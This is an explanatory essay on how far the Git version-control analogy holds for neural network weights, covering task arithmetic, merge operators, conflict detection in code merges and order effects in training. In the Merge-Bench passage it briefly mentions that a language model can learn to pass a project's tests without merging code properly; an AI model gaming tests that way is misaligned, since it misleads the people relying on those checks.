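# Where the version-control analogy for neural network weights breaks down

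## Version control for code and its counterparts in neural network weights

Version control is the practice of recording the successive states of a set of files so that the people working on them can see what changed, combine their work and undo mistakes. Programmers use software for this, now mostly a program called Git. *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge* (Glodny, 2025) reports that over 90% of developers say they use it. A neural network is also software, but its behavior depends on its weights, a list of often billions of numbers that are set by training instead of written by a programmer. Since about 2021, researchers have proposed managing weights the way programmers manage code, with small published changes that other people can merge, test and withdraw. The proposal treats arithmetic on lists of numbers as analogous to editing lines of text. Anyone who maintains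 a model this way needs to know which of Git's guarantees still hold for weights.

### How Git handles code

Take a function that works out what a customer pays:

```
def total(price):
    tax = 0.20
    subtotal = price * (1 + tax)
    shipping = 5
    return subtotal + shipping
```

A programmer who records this file in Git creates a commit, which is a snapshot of the whole project together with its author, the time, a short message and a pointer to its parent, the version it grew out of. People often speak of commits as changes, but Git stores states, and it works out the change between two states only when somebody asks for it. Suppose a second commit raises the shipping charge. The change between the two snapshots, the diff, looks like this:

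```
     subtotal = price * (1 + tax)
-    shipping = 5
+    shipping = 8
     return subtotal + shipping
```

The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign marks the new one. Someone who has never seen the rest of the project can tell what changed and make a good guess at the effect.

A third commit lowers the tax to 0.15, and the shop then decides that the higher shipping charge was a mistake. Going back to the first snapshot would fix the shipping charge but also undo the tax change. A Git revert instead records a new commit that reverses the faulty one and keeps later changes, so the function ends up with shipping at 5 and tax at 0.15.

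A branch is a separate line of development, which Git implements as a named pointer to a commit. A three-way merge combines the work done on two branches. Git finds the most recent commit that both branches descend from, called the base, works out what each branch changed relative to it, and applies both sets of changes to it. If only one branch altered a line, Git keeps the altered line. Glodny explains that Git reverts a faulty commit by the same procedure, merging the current version with the faulty commit's parent and using the faulty commit as the base.

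If one branch sets shipping to 8 and the other sets it to 6, Git has no rule for choosing. It writes both versions into the file between markers and pauses the merge until a person picks one or writes a third. This is a textual conflict. Git compares whole lines and mostly checks only whether they are identical, so two edits far apart in a file can merge without warning and still break the program together. Programmers call this a semantic conflict.

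### Weights, checkpoints and adapters

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence encoded as numbers, into an output through many multiplications and additions. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. Training starts from arbitrary weights and improves them by gradient descent. The computer measures the network's error on some examples (the loss), calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce it, moves all the weights slightly, and repeats. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and they come with no description of what they are for.

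A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment. Restoring a model means loading an old checkpoint, which discards all training since then. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, on narrower data or for a chosen behaviour, such as answering medical questions. It usually changes nearly every weight, so the result takes up as much space as the original.

Adapters avoid storing a full set of changes. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, which can be stored in its own file. In LoRA, a common type of adapter, the addition has low rank, which means it is the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, these might be 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, while a full set of changes would hold 16.8 million.

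### Adding and subtracting what a model has learned

Write $\theta_{\text{base}}$ for the weights before fine-tuning and $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$ for the weights after it. The weight difference, or task vector, is

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}},$$

computed one number at a time. Given several such differences from the same base, task arithmetic builds a new model,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i,$$

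where each $\lambda_i$ sets how strongly one change counts. With two fine-tuned models and both coefficients at ½, the formula gives their plain average. A negative coefficient is the proposed undo. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, give the two uses as "learning by addition" and "forgetting by negation".

A model with three weights is enough to show the mechanics. Two groups, A and B, fine-tune the same base separately, and a third party adds both differences with $\lambda = 1$:

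| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Model A | 2.3 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Difference A | +0.3 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Model B | 1.9 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Difference B | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Merged | 2.2 | −0.6 | 0.3 |

Subtracting difference A from the merged model gives 1.9, −0.6 and 0.7, which is exactly model B. The revert is therefore arithmetically perfect, whatever order the differences were added in. Whether the network's behaviour changes as predictably as its weights is an empirical question.

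Both groups changed the first and third weights, in opposite directions. Two programmers who did that to the same line of code would get a conflict when they merged their changes. Adding the weight changes instead gives 2.2 and 0.3, values that neither group reached by training, without any warning. Nobody could guess from "−0.4" what group A was trying to achieve, either.

Subtraction also has a use with no close parallel in Git. A researcher can fine-tune a copy of the base on something unwanted, such as abusive text, and subtract the resulting difference from the base itself, which never had that training. With the numbers above, the base minus difference A is 1.7, −1.0 and 0.9, a model on the opposite side of the base from A. In Git, reverting a commit that a branch never contained would ordinarily leave the branch unchanged. When this subtraction succeeds, it is evidence that a direction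 in the space of weights corresponds to a behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that subtraction can remove an old change from a model that has since been trained further.

Put together, the mapping looks like this:

| Operation | In Git | Proposed counterpart in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Snapshot of all files | Checkpoint |
| Fork or branch | Copy that develops separately | Fine-tuned copy of a base model |
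| Diff | Lines removed and added | Weight difference $\tau$ |
| Merge | Both changes applied to the base | Sum or average of weight differences |
| Conflict | Report that halts the merge | None in the arithmetic itself |
| Revert | New commit that reverses an old one | Subtraction of $\tau$ |

Merging code in Git requires a common base to identify which version changed what. Weights need one for the further reason that networks can compute the same function with their units in different orders. For example, the network relu(*x*) + relu(−*x*), where relu keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, returns the absolute value of *x*. Its two inner weights are 1 and −1. Swapping the two units changes these weights to −1 and 1 without changing the output. Averaging the two sets of weights makes both inner weights 0, so the averaged network returns zero for every input. A layer with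 *n* units has *n*! possible orderings, and nothing makes two networks trained from separate random starts settle on the same one.

Fine-tuning from a shared checkpoint largely removes this problem, because each unit tends to keep the role it had in the base. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call the shared start the most important condition for joining two language models by a straight line in weight space without a steep rise in loss along the way. They also give a bound. If $L$ limits how fast the slope of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ can change, then

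$$\mathcal{L}\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \le \tfrac{L}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2 .$$

The closer the two models' weights are, the lower the bound on how much averaging them can raise the loss, and models fine-tuned from the same base usually have similar weights. But the loss sums up error over many examples, so a merged model can stay well within the bound and still lose a particular ability that one of the two models had.

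### Who proposed the analogy, and what they hoped for

Eric Chu, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, outlined the analogy in an undated note, *A paradigm of Git for models, and interpretable model diffs*. The note appears to predate December 2021, since a later edit refers to an essay from that month. Chu treats fine-tuning as a fork, and adapters or the checkpoints saved during training as diffs, though a checkpoint is strictly a snapshot and so closer to a commit. He raises merging two forks of a language model only as a question.

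Chu mainly wanted a diff that people could read. A small gain on a leaderboard does not show what a new model has learned, and two models with equal accuracy may have learned quite different things. The note also discusses conflicts, using the example of a language model that trains every day on the news, with a separate adapter for each day or outlet. The morning's headlines should not make such a model less sure that Platonic solids are convex. Chu observed that overlaps between updates are fairly easy to find if each update comes with a list of the weights it may change, but he left open what to do about them.

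*A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software*, a December 2021 essay by the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel, turned the comparison into a research programme. Raffel complained that developers download popular models tens of millions of times, yet the groups that release those models almost never update them. Training a large model is expensive (he cited an estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3), so a few rich companies make them and most researchers have no part in it. By contrast, volunteers have contributed thousands of fixes to the programming language Python over decades. Raffel hoped that tools like Git would let a scattered community build models the same way, and so move some power away from the large companies.

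In his essay, Raffel goes through each part of the open-source workflow and acknowledges where it doesn't fit neural networks. A patch to code is small, but gradient descent changes every weight at every step, so keeping a complete history is infeasible. He proposed training methods that change less of the model. He and two colleagues had found that updating as few as 0.5% of a model's weights could give performance similar to training them all, provided they picked the weights with the most influence on the output. He also suggested adapters and models made of separate submodules that a contributor could replace one at a time.

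For merging, his baseline was to average the contributors' weights, and he noted that this can do worse when the contributors train on different kinds of data. This limitation is awkward because different data is a large part of the reason to have several contributors. He and Michael Matena had developed a weighted average that counts each model's most important weights more heavily. He also expected no conflicts between separate adapters or submodules.

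He was more troubled by testing. Maintainers of code run automated tests before they accept a change. The nearest equivalent for a pre-trained model was to fine-tune it on dozens of tasks for every proposed change, with hundreds or thousands of training steps per task, and measure the results. *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, a shorter version of the argument that he published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2023, adds a difficulty that cheaper computing would not remove. It quotes the software engineer Christian Kästner, who says the challenge is to judge whether a model is "acceptable", not whether it is "correct". Unlike a test of the shipping function, which has a right answer, a test of a language model usually produces a score, and someone has to judge how high that score should be.

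Raffel's scheme for version numbers has the same difficulty. Under semantic versioning, a convention for numbering software releases, version 1.0.1 fixes bugs in 1.0.0, version 1.1.0 adds features without breaking programs that rely on the old release, and version 2.0.0 may break them. Raffel suggested that a model's 1.0.1 should change only some of the weights and guarantee no significant loss of performance on the tasks the model supports. That guarantee would cover only the tasks listed as supported.

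The 2021 essay illustrates how this might work with an invented language model called CLAMP. Two institutions improve the model in parallel, and the maintainers combine their updates into version 1.0.1. A third group adds a test for English written by non-native speakers. The test later shows that an attempt to shrink the model has damaged it, and the maintainers reject the change. Merging the two parallel updates is the hardest step, but the essay covers it in a single sentence, stating that they can "fortunately" be merged.

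### The results that made it look practical

About a year after the essay, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced a simple method for that step, called task arithmetic. It is the oldest of the six merging methods that Hitit and colleagues compare. Ilharco and colleagues tested it on several image and text models. Adding weight differences together could improve one model on several tasks at once. Subtracting a difference lowered performance on the task it came from and left unrelated control tasks mostly unaffected. When task A relates to task B as C relates to D, combining the differences from A, B and C could improve performance on D without any training data from D. All this took only addition and subtraction, with no further training, which helps explain why people began to think of weight differences as patches.

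Those experiments used clearly distinct tasks, which makes merging easier. Hitit and colleagues tested conditions closer to those of open-source models. For each of four language models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, they collected twelve publicly available fine-tuned versions whose purposes overlapped or clashed, merged random selections of them, and scored the results on sixteen benchmarks. Only task arithmetic improved reliably on the base model, generally by less than 1% on average. TIES-Merging, one of the newer methods, does look for a kind of conflict. Where differences would move a weight in opposite directions, it discards the ones that go against the consensus. Its merged models performed about as well as the base model.

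Even the positive result falls well short of a clean merge in Git, which keeps every edit from both sides. An average score can rise slightly even if some contributions are lost.

None of this has slowed the adoption of merging, but record-keeping has lagged behind. Song and Zheng describe merging as a mainstream part of language-model development. *Model Merging* (2026) likens it to branching and integration in software and cites Git-Theta, an extension of Git for weights. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that people who share language models alternate between fine-tuning and merging, much as programmers branch and merge, but rarely preserve a structured history of the merges. Without a record of the base model, nobody can compute the weight difference in order to subtract it.

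### Five properties to test

Programmers rely on version control because of a few properties they seldom need to state. Each one is open to question for neural network weights.

- Locality. A change sits in an identifiable place and leaves everything else as it was. The shipping commit altered one line out of five.
- Readability: a person can look at the diff and tell what the change does.
- Independence from order, so that merging A and then B gives the same result as merging B and then A. Git itself does not always manage this, as Glodny shows, so the fair comparison is with Git as it works in practice.
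- Conflict warning. When two changes clash, the tool reports it before anyone uses the result. Git does so for clashes in the text, and only for those.
- Tests that certify a merge or a revert. After a merge they would have to establish that both contributions still work. After a revert they would have to establish that the withdrawn behaviour is gone, including on inputs that nobody thought to try, and that the later changes have survived.

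## Formal results and repository studies on merging source code

Source code merges go wrong often enough that researchers have tried to define a correct merge, prove individual merges correct and count the incorrect ones. The fair standard for merging weights is what source code merge tools achieve in practice.

### Correct merges as pushouts

*A Categorical Theory of Patches* (Mimram and Di Giusto, 2013) treats a file as a sequence of lines. A patch inserts or deletes lines and keeps the surviving ones in order. For example, two people start with a file of two lines, *a b*. One inserts two lines between *a* and *b*, giving *a c c b*, and the other adds two lines at the end, giving *a b c d*. The merge is *a c c b c d*, the smallest file that contains both changes.

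Category theory, the branch of mathematics they use, has a name for such a smallest result: a pushout. Write $f: O \to A$ and $g: O \to B$ for the patches that lead from the original file $O$ to the two edited versions. A merge $M$ needs two further patches, $i_1: A \to M$ and $i_2: B \to M$, such that both routes from $O$ to $M$ have the same effect:

$$i_1 \circ f = i_2 \circ g.$$

Many files meet this condition, including files with irrelevant extra lines. $M$ is the pushout if exactly one patch from $M$ to each of the others agrees with the patches from $A$ and $B$. In other words, $M$ contains both changes and nothing else.

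Sometimes no such file exists. Suppose one person inserts *c* between *a* and *b*, and another inserts *d* in the same place. Both *a c d b* and *a d c b* contain the two changes, but a patch cannot reorder lines, so no patch turns one file into the other while keeping *c* and *d*. Neither file is therefore the smallest, and Mimram and Di Giusto call the two patches conflicting. To represent the result anyway, they allow files whose lines are only partly ordered, with *c* and *d* both between *a* and *b* but neither ahead of the other. Git's conflict markers represent much the same thing. Two weight differences, by contrast, always have a sum.

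Mori and Hashimoto (2025), in *On the Correctness of Software Merge*, turned this idea into a check on real merge tools. They require the merged file to be grammatically valid code and to contain all the edits from both branches and no others, with any shared edit applied once. Their checker looks for four faults:

- code in the merge that came from neither branch
- an insertion that got lost
- code that disappeared although both branches kept it
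- code that came back although one branch had deleted it

Mori and Hashimoto ran nine tools on 43,774 file merges from 76 Java projects. Git merged 31,533 files without reporting a conflict. All of these were valid code, and only 40 had one of the four faults they checked for, usually extra code such as a duplicated block. Some research tools did far worse. IntelliMerge produced invalid code in 19,565 of its 37,541 conflict-free merges. Mori and Hashimoto's own tool made no errors, although their checker and their tool both rely on their own software for comparing programs.

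Of 2,582 merges that developers had completed by hand after Git reported a conflict, 711 failed the same check. Often the developer had kept one side and dropped the other, or had added new code, which may have been what the project needed. The criteria cover the structure of the merged code, not its behaviour.

### Where order matters

Two patches commute if applying them in either order gives the same file, after an adjustment to the line numbers. Write $s_i$ for inserting a line at position $i$, with the rightmost operation applied first. Mimram and Di Giusto's rule for insertions is

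$$s_i \, s_j = s_{j+1} \, s_i \qquad \text{for } i \le j.$$

Inserting a line at position 5 and then one at position 2 has the same effect as inserting at position 2 and then at position 6, because the insertion at position 2 pushes later lines down by one. In a plain sum, weight differences can be added in any order without such an adjustment. But when two people insert different lines at the same position, shifting positions doesn't determine whose line comes first, which is the conflict described above.

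Some version-control programs store patches and build on this property. The developers of Darcs, one such program, worked out a theory of patches based on how they commute, and went through several designs for representing conflicts. Pijul, a newer program, also works with patches. Git stores snapshots, so it has to reconstruct the changes from the texts. *Merging with diff3* (2017) explains that it does this with an algorithm called diff3, which dates from 1988. Khanna, Kunal and Pierce (2007) described the algorithm formally. The blog post *Shortcomings of Diff3* notes that running it repeatedly can keep changing the result.

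Comparing texts means guessing which lines correspond, and the guess can depend on when the merge happens. Suppose a file contains the two lines `start()` and `stop()`. One branch adds `log()` between them. The other branch makes two commits: it puts `pause()` at the top, and then puts a second `start()` and `stop()` above that. A tool that settles for the first match it finds will produce these files:

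```
merged after each commit     merged once, at the end
start()                      start()
stop()                       log()
pause()                      stop()
start()                      pause()
log()                        start()
stop()                       stop()
```

In the right-hand column, the tool has treated the new pair of lines as the old pair, so `log()` is in the wrong place. The changes are identical in both columns, and neither merge reports a conflict. A related difficulty arises when two branches have already merged from each other, because they may then have two equally recent common ancestors. *Evaluation of Version Control Merge Tools* (Schesch, Featherman and colleagues, 2024) describes one Git strategy that picks either ancestor arbitrarily, while the current default merges the ancestors first and uses the result as the base. Glodny calls Git's algorithms "not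 well understood", despite their wide use.

The order of merged changes can also affect what the program does. Barbosa, Borba and Da Silva (2025), in *Detecção de Conflitos Semânticos com Testes Gerados por LLM*, give the example of a function that tidies text. One developer adds a call that reduces repeated spaces to one, and another adds a call that deletes repeated words. The merged function reduces the spaces first. Given "HELLO HELLO WORLD" with double spaces, it reduces the spaces, then deletes the second HELLO, which leaves a new double space. In the opposite order, the calls would have removed both the repeated word and the extra spaces.

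### Clean merges that break the program

The text-tidying function is a case of semantic conflict, and the shop's pricing function can show a simpler one. Suppose the function forgets a packaging fee of 1, and two programmers notice. Each fixes it on a separate branch, in a different line:

```
def total(price):
    tax = 0.20
    subtotal = price * (1 + tax) + 1    # branch A
    shipping = 5
    return subtotal + shipping + 1      # branch B
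```

An unchanged line separates the two edits, so Git merges them without a warning and the customer pays the fee twice. For a price of 10, the original function returns 17, each branch returns 18 and the merged function returns 19.

The example adapts one by Sousa, Dillig and Lahiri (2018), in *Verifying Semantic Conflict-Freedom in Three-Way Program Merges*, who define what a merge should do in terms of the values a program returns. Let $O$, $A$, $B$ and $M$ be the base, the two branches and the merge. The merge is semantically conflict-free if, for every input $s$ and every output $i$,

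$$
\begin{aligned}
O_i(s) \ne A_i(s) &\;\Rightarrow\; M_i(s) = A_i(s),\\
O_i(s) \ne B_i(s) &\;\Rightarrow\; M_i(s) = B_i(s),\\
O_i(s) = A_i(s) = B_i(s) &\;\Rightarrow\; M_i(s) = O_i(s).
\end{aligned}
$$

If a branch changed an output, the merge must return that branch's value, and if neither branch changed it, the merge must keep the original value. The merged pricing function fails this definition because branch A changed 17 to 18 and the merge returns 19. If branch B had charged a fee of 2, no merge could have satisfied the definition, because the result would have to be both 18 and 19.

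The definition is strict enough to count charging both fees as a conflict even when that is correct, as it would be if the programmers had meant to add one fee for packaging and another for gift wrapping. The definition is a substitute for the programmers' intentions, which the code doesn't record.

Sousa and colleagues built SafeMerge, a tool that tries to prove the property for Java methods. It lines up the four versions and separates the statements they share from those that differ. It treats each shared stretch as an unknown function of the variables it depends on, and analyses the differing statements in all four versions together. An automatic theorem prover then checks whether the property holds for all inputs. This took half a second per merge on average.

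The test cases for SafeMerge came from the histories of nine popular Java projects. In 1,998 merges, both branches had changed the same source file. In 235 cases, both had changed the same method and the merged method differed from the base and from both branches. Removing methods without side effects and code that SafeMerge couldn't handle left 52 cases. The tool verified 39 of these and warned about the other 13, of which 11 were real conflicts under the paper's definition and two were false alarms.

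SafeMerge issued five of its warnings for merges where a text-based tool reported no conflict. These five included both false alarms, so three of the 38 textually clean merges violated the definition. The other eight warnings concerned merges that developers had probably resolved by hand, sometimes by deliberately dropping one side's change. SafeMerge also verified six merges where the text-based tool had reported a conflict, so a result respecting both changes was possible in those cases.

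SafeMerge analyses one class at a time, and its proofs assume that code in other classes has not changed. It also doesn't handle concurrent programs. In *Automatic Detection and Resolution of Software Merge Conflicts*, Shen and Meng (2021) collected four conflicts that affected run-time behaviour and judged that SafeMerge could have caught none of them, because each involved edits in separate parts of the program.

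### Catching conflicts with unit tests

Running the code avoids some of these limits. A unit test is a short program that calls one piece of code and checks the result. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (Da Silva, Borba and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that generates such tests for each branch and runs them on the base, both branches and the merge. The tool reports a conflict when the results match one of two patterns.

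In one pattern, a test passes on a branch but fails on both the base and the merge, so the merge has lost something the branch achieved. A test that expects `total(10)` to be 18 would expose the double fee this way. In the other pattern, a test passes on the base and both branches but fails on the merge. Da Silva and colleagues illustrate it with a function that makes two calls to remove extra spaces. Two developers notice the redundancy, and each deletes a different call. Either deletion alone is harmless, but the merged function has neither call.

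The tool was tested on 85 pairs of changes from 51 merges, after researchers had worked out by hand which pairs interfered. It found 9 of the 28 real conflicts and raised three false alarms. A warning from the tool is therefore worth checking, but the lack of one is little evidence that two changes don't interfere.

Barbosa and colleagues had a language model, Code Llama 70B, write the tests instead. On 79 cases with 29 conflicts, the tests found five conflicts across all the settings they tried, including one that the earlier test generators had missed. Generating the tests took more than five days, and at best 12% of them compiled. Code Llama is an old model, so these low figures are weak evidence of what current models could do. A better test generator would still have to choose an input that exposes the conflict.

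### How often clean merges are wrong

Schesch and colleagues studied how often merges fail. They started from 42,092 Java repositories and kept those whose latest version passed its own tests. From these they took merges that changed Java code and whose parent versions both passed their tests, so that a failure after the merge would very probably be the merge tool's fault. They included branches that developers had since deleted, which earlier studies had left out, and ran each test up to five times to allow for tests that fail at random. The results cover 5,983 merges from 1,120 repositories.

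| Tool | Passed tests | Reported a conflict | Clean but failed to build or failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git (default) | 2,748 | 3,078 | 157 |
| Spork | 3,260 | 2,080 | 643 |
| IntelliMerge | 1,434 | 1,582 | 2,967 |

Git stopped at a conflict in about half of the merges. It completed 2,905, of which 157 (5.4%) were broken. The true share is probably higher, because the tests in a sample of the projects covered only 53% of the code on average. Schesch and colleagues also cite an industrial study that found 1% of clean merges incorrect and another study that found over 9%. The rate depends on the projects and on how the researchers check the merges. Some of these failures are easy to catch. If one branch renames the function `mult` to `multiply` while the other adds a call to `mult`, the merged program calls a function that no longer exists, and in Java the compiler reports the error.

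Spork, which compares the structure of programs instead of their lines, completes more merges correctly than Git but also breaks four times as many. To weigh one against the other, Schesch and colleagues let *k* be the cost of an incorrect merge relative to that of a reported conflict. With *U* reported conflicts and *I* incorrect merges out of *N*, a tool saves the fraction

$$1 - \frac{U + kI}{N}$$

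of the work of merging everything by hand. Spork comes out ahead of Git only while *k* is below about 2. Above about 6, it is worse than having no merge tool at all. Nobody has measured *k*, but a silent failure is likely to cost more than a reported conflict, because a conflict report tells the programmer where to look. A merge operator for weights that never reports a conflict has *U* = 0, so its value depends entirely on how many of its merges are bad and how much each of them costs.

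Resolving the reported conflicts is still hard to automate. *Merge-Bench* (2026) collected 7,938 conflicting passages from 1,439 repositories, and a language model trained for the task reproduced the developers' resolution exactly in 49% of cases. The benchmark compares the model's text with the developers' and runs no tests, because a model can learn in training to pass a project's tests without merging the code properly.

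Code consists of discrete units such as lines, statements and methods, so a merge tool can list the ones each branch changed and concentrate on the places where the changes meet. The programming language's semantics also define what each statement does, so SafeMerge can cover every possible input with one proof, and a programmer can trace a failed test to particular statements. Each tool still catches only some conflicts, but several can check the same merge. Weights have no comparable units or semantics, so finding interference between weight differences requires other methods.

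## Proofs and measurements on whether merging order matters

Git can produce different files from the same changes, depending on when and in what order people merge them. Whether weights have the same problem depends on the merge operator, the rule that turns several models into one. Three algebraic properties of the operator are relevant. Here $f(a,b)$ is the result of merging models $a$ and $b$.

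- An operator is commutative if $f(a,b) = f(b,a)$. Two people who merge the same pair of models then get the same result, whichever model each of them started from.
- It is associative if $f(f(a,b),c) = f(a,f(b,c))$. One group can merge *a* and *b* before adding *c*, another can start with *b* and *c*, and both end up with the same model.
- It is idempotent if $f(a,a) = a$, so a model that arrives twice by accident does no harm.

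If a merge operator has all three properties, a team can share and merge models in any order and grouping, with repeats, and everyone will end up with the same weights. Some distributed databases use data structures with these properties, called conflict-free replicated data types, to make copies on different machines match without a central server.

### Adding weight differences

Task arithmetic adds fixed weight differences to a fixed base, so it is commutative and associative, apart from rounding in the last digits. The common claim that merging depends on order is therefore too broad. It is false for task arithmetic, the simplest method, provided that everyone computes their differences from the same base and scales each difference only once. Task arithmetic isn't idempotent, though, so merging the same difference twice adds it twice.

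Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Merging Models on the Fly Without Retraining*, measured the effect of order directly. They fine-tuned copies of CLIP, a model that converts images into lists of numbers, on up to 20 image-classification tasks. They then merged the copies one at a time, as if the models had arrived over a period of months, and repeated this in ten shuffled orders. For the smallest version of CLIP, the average accuracy in per cent and its standard deviation across the ten orders were:

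| Operator | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 66.3 ± 0.0 | 65.4 ± 0.0 | 61.1 ± 0.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 67.5 ± 0.0 | 66.5 ± 0.0 | 60.6 ± 0.0 |
| TIES-Merging | 49.0 ± 10.2 | 66.2 ± 0.6 | 59.9 ± 0.7 |
| OPCM | 75.5 ± 0.5 | 71.9 ± 0.3 | 65.7 ± 0.2 |

Order made no difference to averaging or task arithmetic, but their merges were less accurate than the eight separate fine-tuned models, which average 90.4%. TIES-Merging varied widely with order on eight tasks, and its mean was barely above the 48.1% that the base model scores without fine-tuning. OPCM, the method Tang and colleagues propose, removes from each new weight difference the part that overlaps with the changes already merged, then rescales the total. Its result depends on order in principle, but in these tests the standard deviation across orders never exceeded half a point, and OPCM had the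 highest accuracy throughout.

### Averaging, spherical interpolation and trimming

Averaging two models at a time scales the earlier contributions again at every merge. With $f(a,b) = (a+b)/2$, the two groupings of three models give

$$f(f(a,b),c) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a+b}{2} + c\right) = \frac{a+b+2c}{4},$$

$$f(a,f(b,c)) = \frac{1}{2}\left(a + \frac{b+c}{2}\right) = \frac{2a+b+c}{4}.$$

The model that joins last counts for half of the result. If the three models have the values 0, 0 and 4 for some weight, the first grouping gives 2, the second gives 1, and the average of all three is 1.33. The imbalance grows with the number of models. In a sequence of five merged this way, the last counts for 1/2 and the first for 1/16. Keeping count of the models merged so far makes it possible to give each an equal share, as the averages in the table do.

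Spherical interpolation (SLERP) moves from one model towards the other along an arc instead of a straight line, which keeps the merged weights from shrinking. When SLERP is used to merge three models, the result can depend on which two are merged first. *Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types for Neural Network Model Merging* (Gillespie, 2026) gives an example with three models of three weights each: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Merging the first two halfway gives (0.707, 0.707, 0), and merging that with the third gives (0.500, 0.500, 0.707). Merging the second and third models first, then merging the result with the first, gives (0.707, 0.500, 0.500). Swapping the two models in a single merge also changes the result unless the merge is halfway. For example, going 30% of the way from the first model to the second gives a different result from going 30% of the way from the second to the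 first.

TIES-Merging trims the smallest entries of each weight difference before combining them. Which entries are smallest can change after a merge. Gillespie shows this with *a* = (10, 1, 0.1), *b* = (0.1, 10, 1) and *c* = (1, 0.1, 10), setting the smallest entry of each to zero before averaging:

| Step | Merging *a* and *b* first | Merging *b* and *c* first |
|---|---|---|
| Trim the first pair | (10, 1, 0) and (0, 10, 1) | (0, 10, 1) and (1, 0, 10) |
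| Average them | (5, 5.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 5, 5.5) |
| Trim the result and the remaining one | (5, 5.5, 0) and (1, 0, 10) | (0, 5, 5.5) and (10, 1, 0) |
| Average them | (3, 2.75, 5) | (5, 3, 2.75) |

This simplifies TIES, which also takes a vote on the sign of each entry and leaves the trimmed zeros out of the average. All the numbers here are positive, so the vote changes nothing. Leaving out the zeros changes the final results to (5.5, 5.5, 10) and (10, 5.5, 5.5), so the two groupings still differ.

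### An audit of 26 merge operators

Gillespie tested 26 merge operators for commutativity, associativity and idempotence. Fifteen came from peer-reviewed papers, and the rest were variants or community tools. On 4 × 4 tables of numbers, 21 were commutative and 14 were idempotent. Only task arithmetic was associative, and no operator had all three properties.

Gillespie traces the failures to steps that nearly all the operators include: dividing by the number or size of the inputs, projecting the result onto a surface such as a sphere, or dropping entries below a threshold. He offers this as an explanation of the pattern and leaves open which operators could have all three properties. Some trivial operators are commutative, associative and idempotent, such as taking the larger of the two values for every weight, but there is no reason to expect that one to produce a good model.

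The count of commutative operators can mislead. At least three of the five that failed the commutativity test drop entries at random, and Gillespie ran them without fixing the random seed, so they would give different results even for the same models in the same order. SLERP passed because the test used only the halfway point.

Gillespie repeated the audit on 128 × 128 pieces of real weights from fine-tuned versions of two language models. Three operators passed the associativity test on GPT-2 XL and four on Mistral-7B. Gillespie attributes the extra passes to coincidence, because the test ignores differences below 0.00001. One operator that passed on GPT-2 XL failed when the pieces were 512 × 512.

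The audit has a single author, who has applied for a patent on the remedy the paper proposes. More importantly, it compares weights and never runs the merged models. Two groupings can give different weights and still produce models that answer the same way, so a failed test doesn't show how much the order will affect the merged model's answers.

### Why the order of training matters

Adding weight differences gives the same result in any order only if the differences are fixed in advance. When one model is trained on task A and then on task B, the order can affect the result, because training on B starts from weights that training on A has already changed.

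The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let $g_A$ be the gradient of the loss on task A, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and let $\eta$ be the step size, also called the learning rate. The Hessian $H_A$ is the table of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. All of these are taken at the starting weights $\theta$. One step on A leads to $\theta - \eta g_A$. At that point the gradient for B is no longer $g_B$ but approximately $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$, so a step on B leads to

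$$\theta_{AB} = \theta - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B g_A + O(\eta^3),$$

where $O(\eta^3)$ stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as $\eta^3$. Swapping A and B gives the result of the opposite order, and subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} = \eta^2\,(H_B g_A - H_A g_B) + O(\eta^3).$$

Sweeney (2026) proves the formula in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, with a bound on the remainder. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) extends the point to longer sequences of steps, where all orders agree in the terms proportional to $\eta$ and start to differ at $\eta^2$. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) points out that the smaller terms can still depend on order even when the $\eta^2$ term is zero.

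A model with a single weight shows the effect. The two losses are $L_A = \theta^2/2$, which is lowest at 0, and $L_B = (\theta-1)^2/2$, which is lowest at 1. Their gradients are $\theta$ and $\theta - 1$, and both Hessians equal 1. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ with $\eta = 0.1$.

- With A first, the gradient for A is 0, so the weight stays at 0. The step on B then moves it to 0.10.
- With B first, the weight moves to 0.10. The step on A then moves it back by 0.1 × 0.10, to 0.09.

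The formula gives a gap of 0.1² × (0 − (−1)) = 0.01, which is exact here because the losses are quadratic. If two people had each started from the same base of 0, A's weight difference would have been 0 and B's 0.10, which sum to 0.10 in either order. After the step on B, the same training on A produces a difference of −0.01, so a weight difference depends on where the training started as well as on the data.

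The formula is accurate for real networks when the steps are few and small. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured the gap on several small image networks and found it was 0.99 to 1.00 times the predicted size for step sizes up to 0.01.

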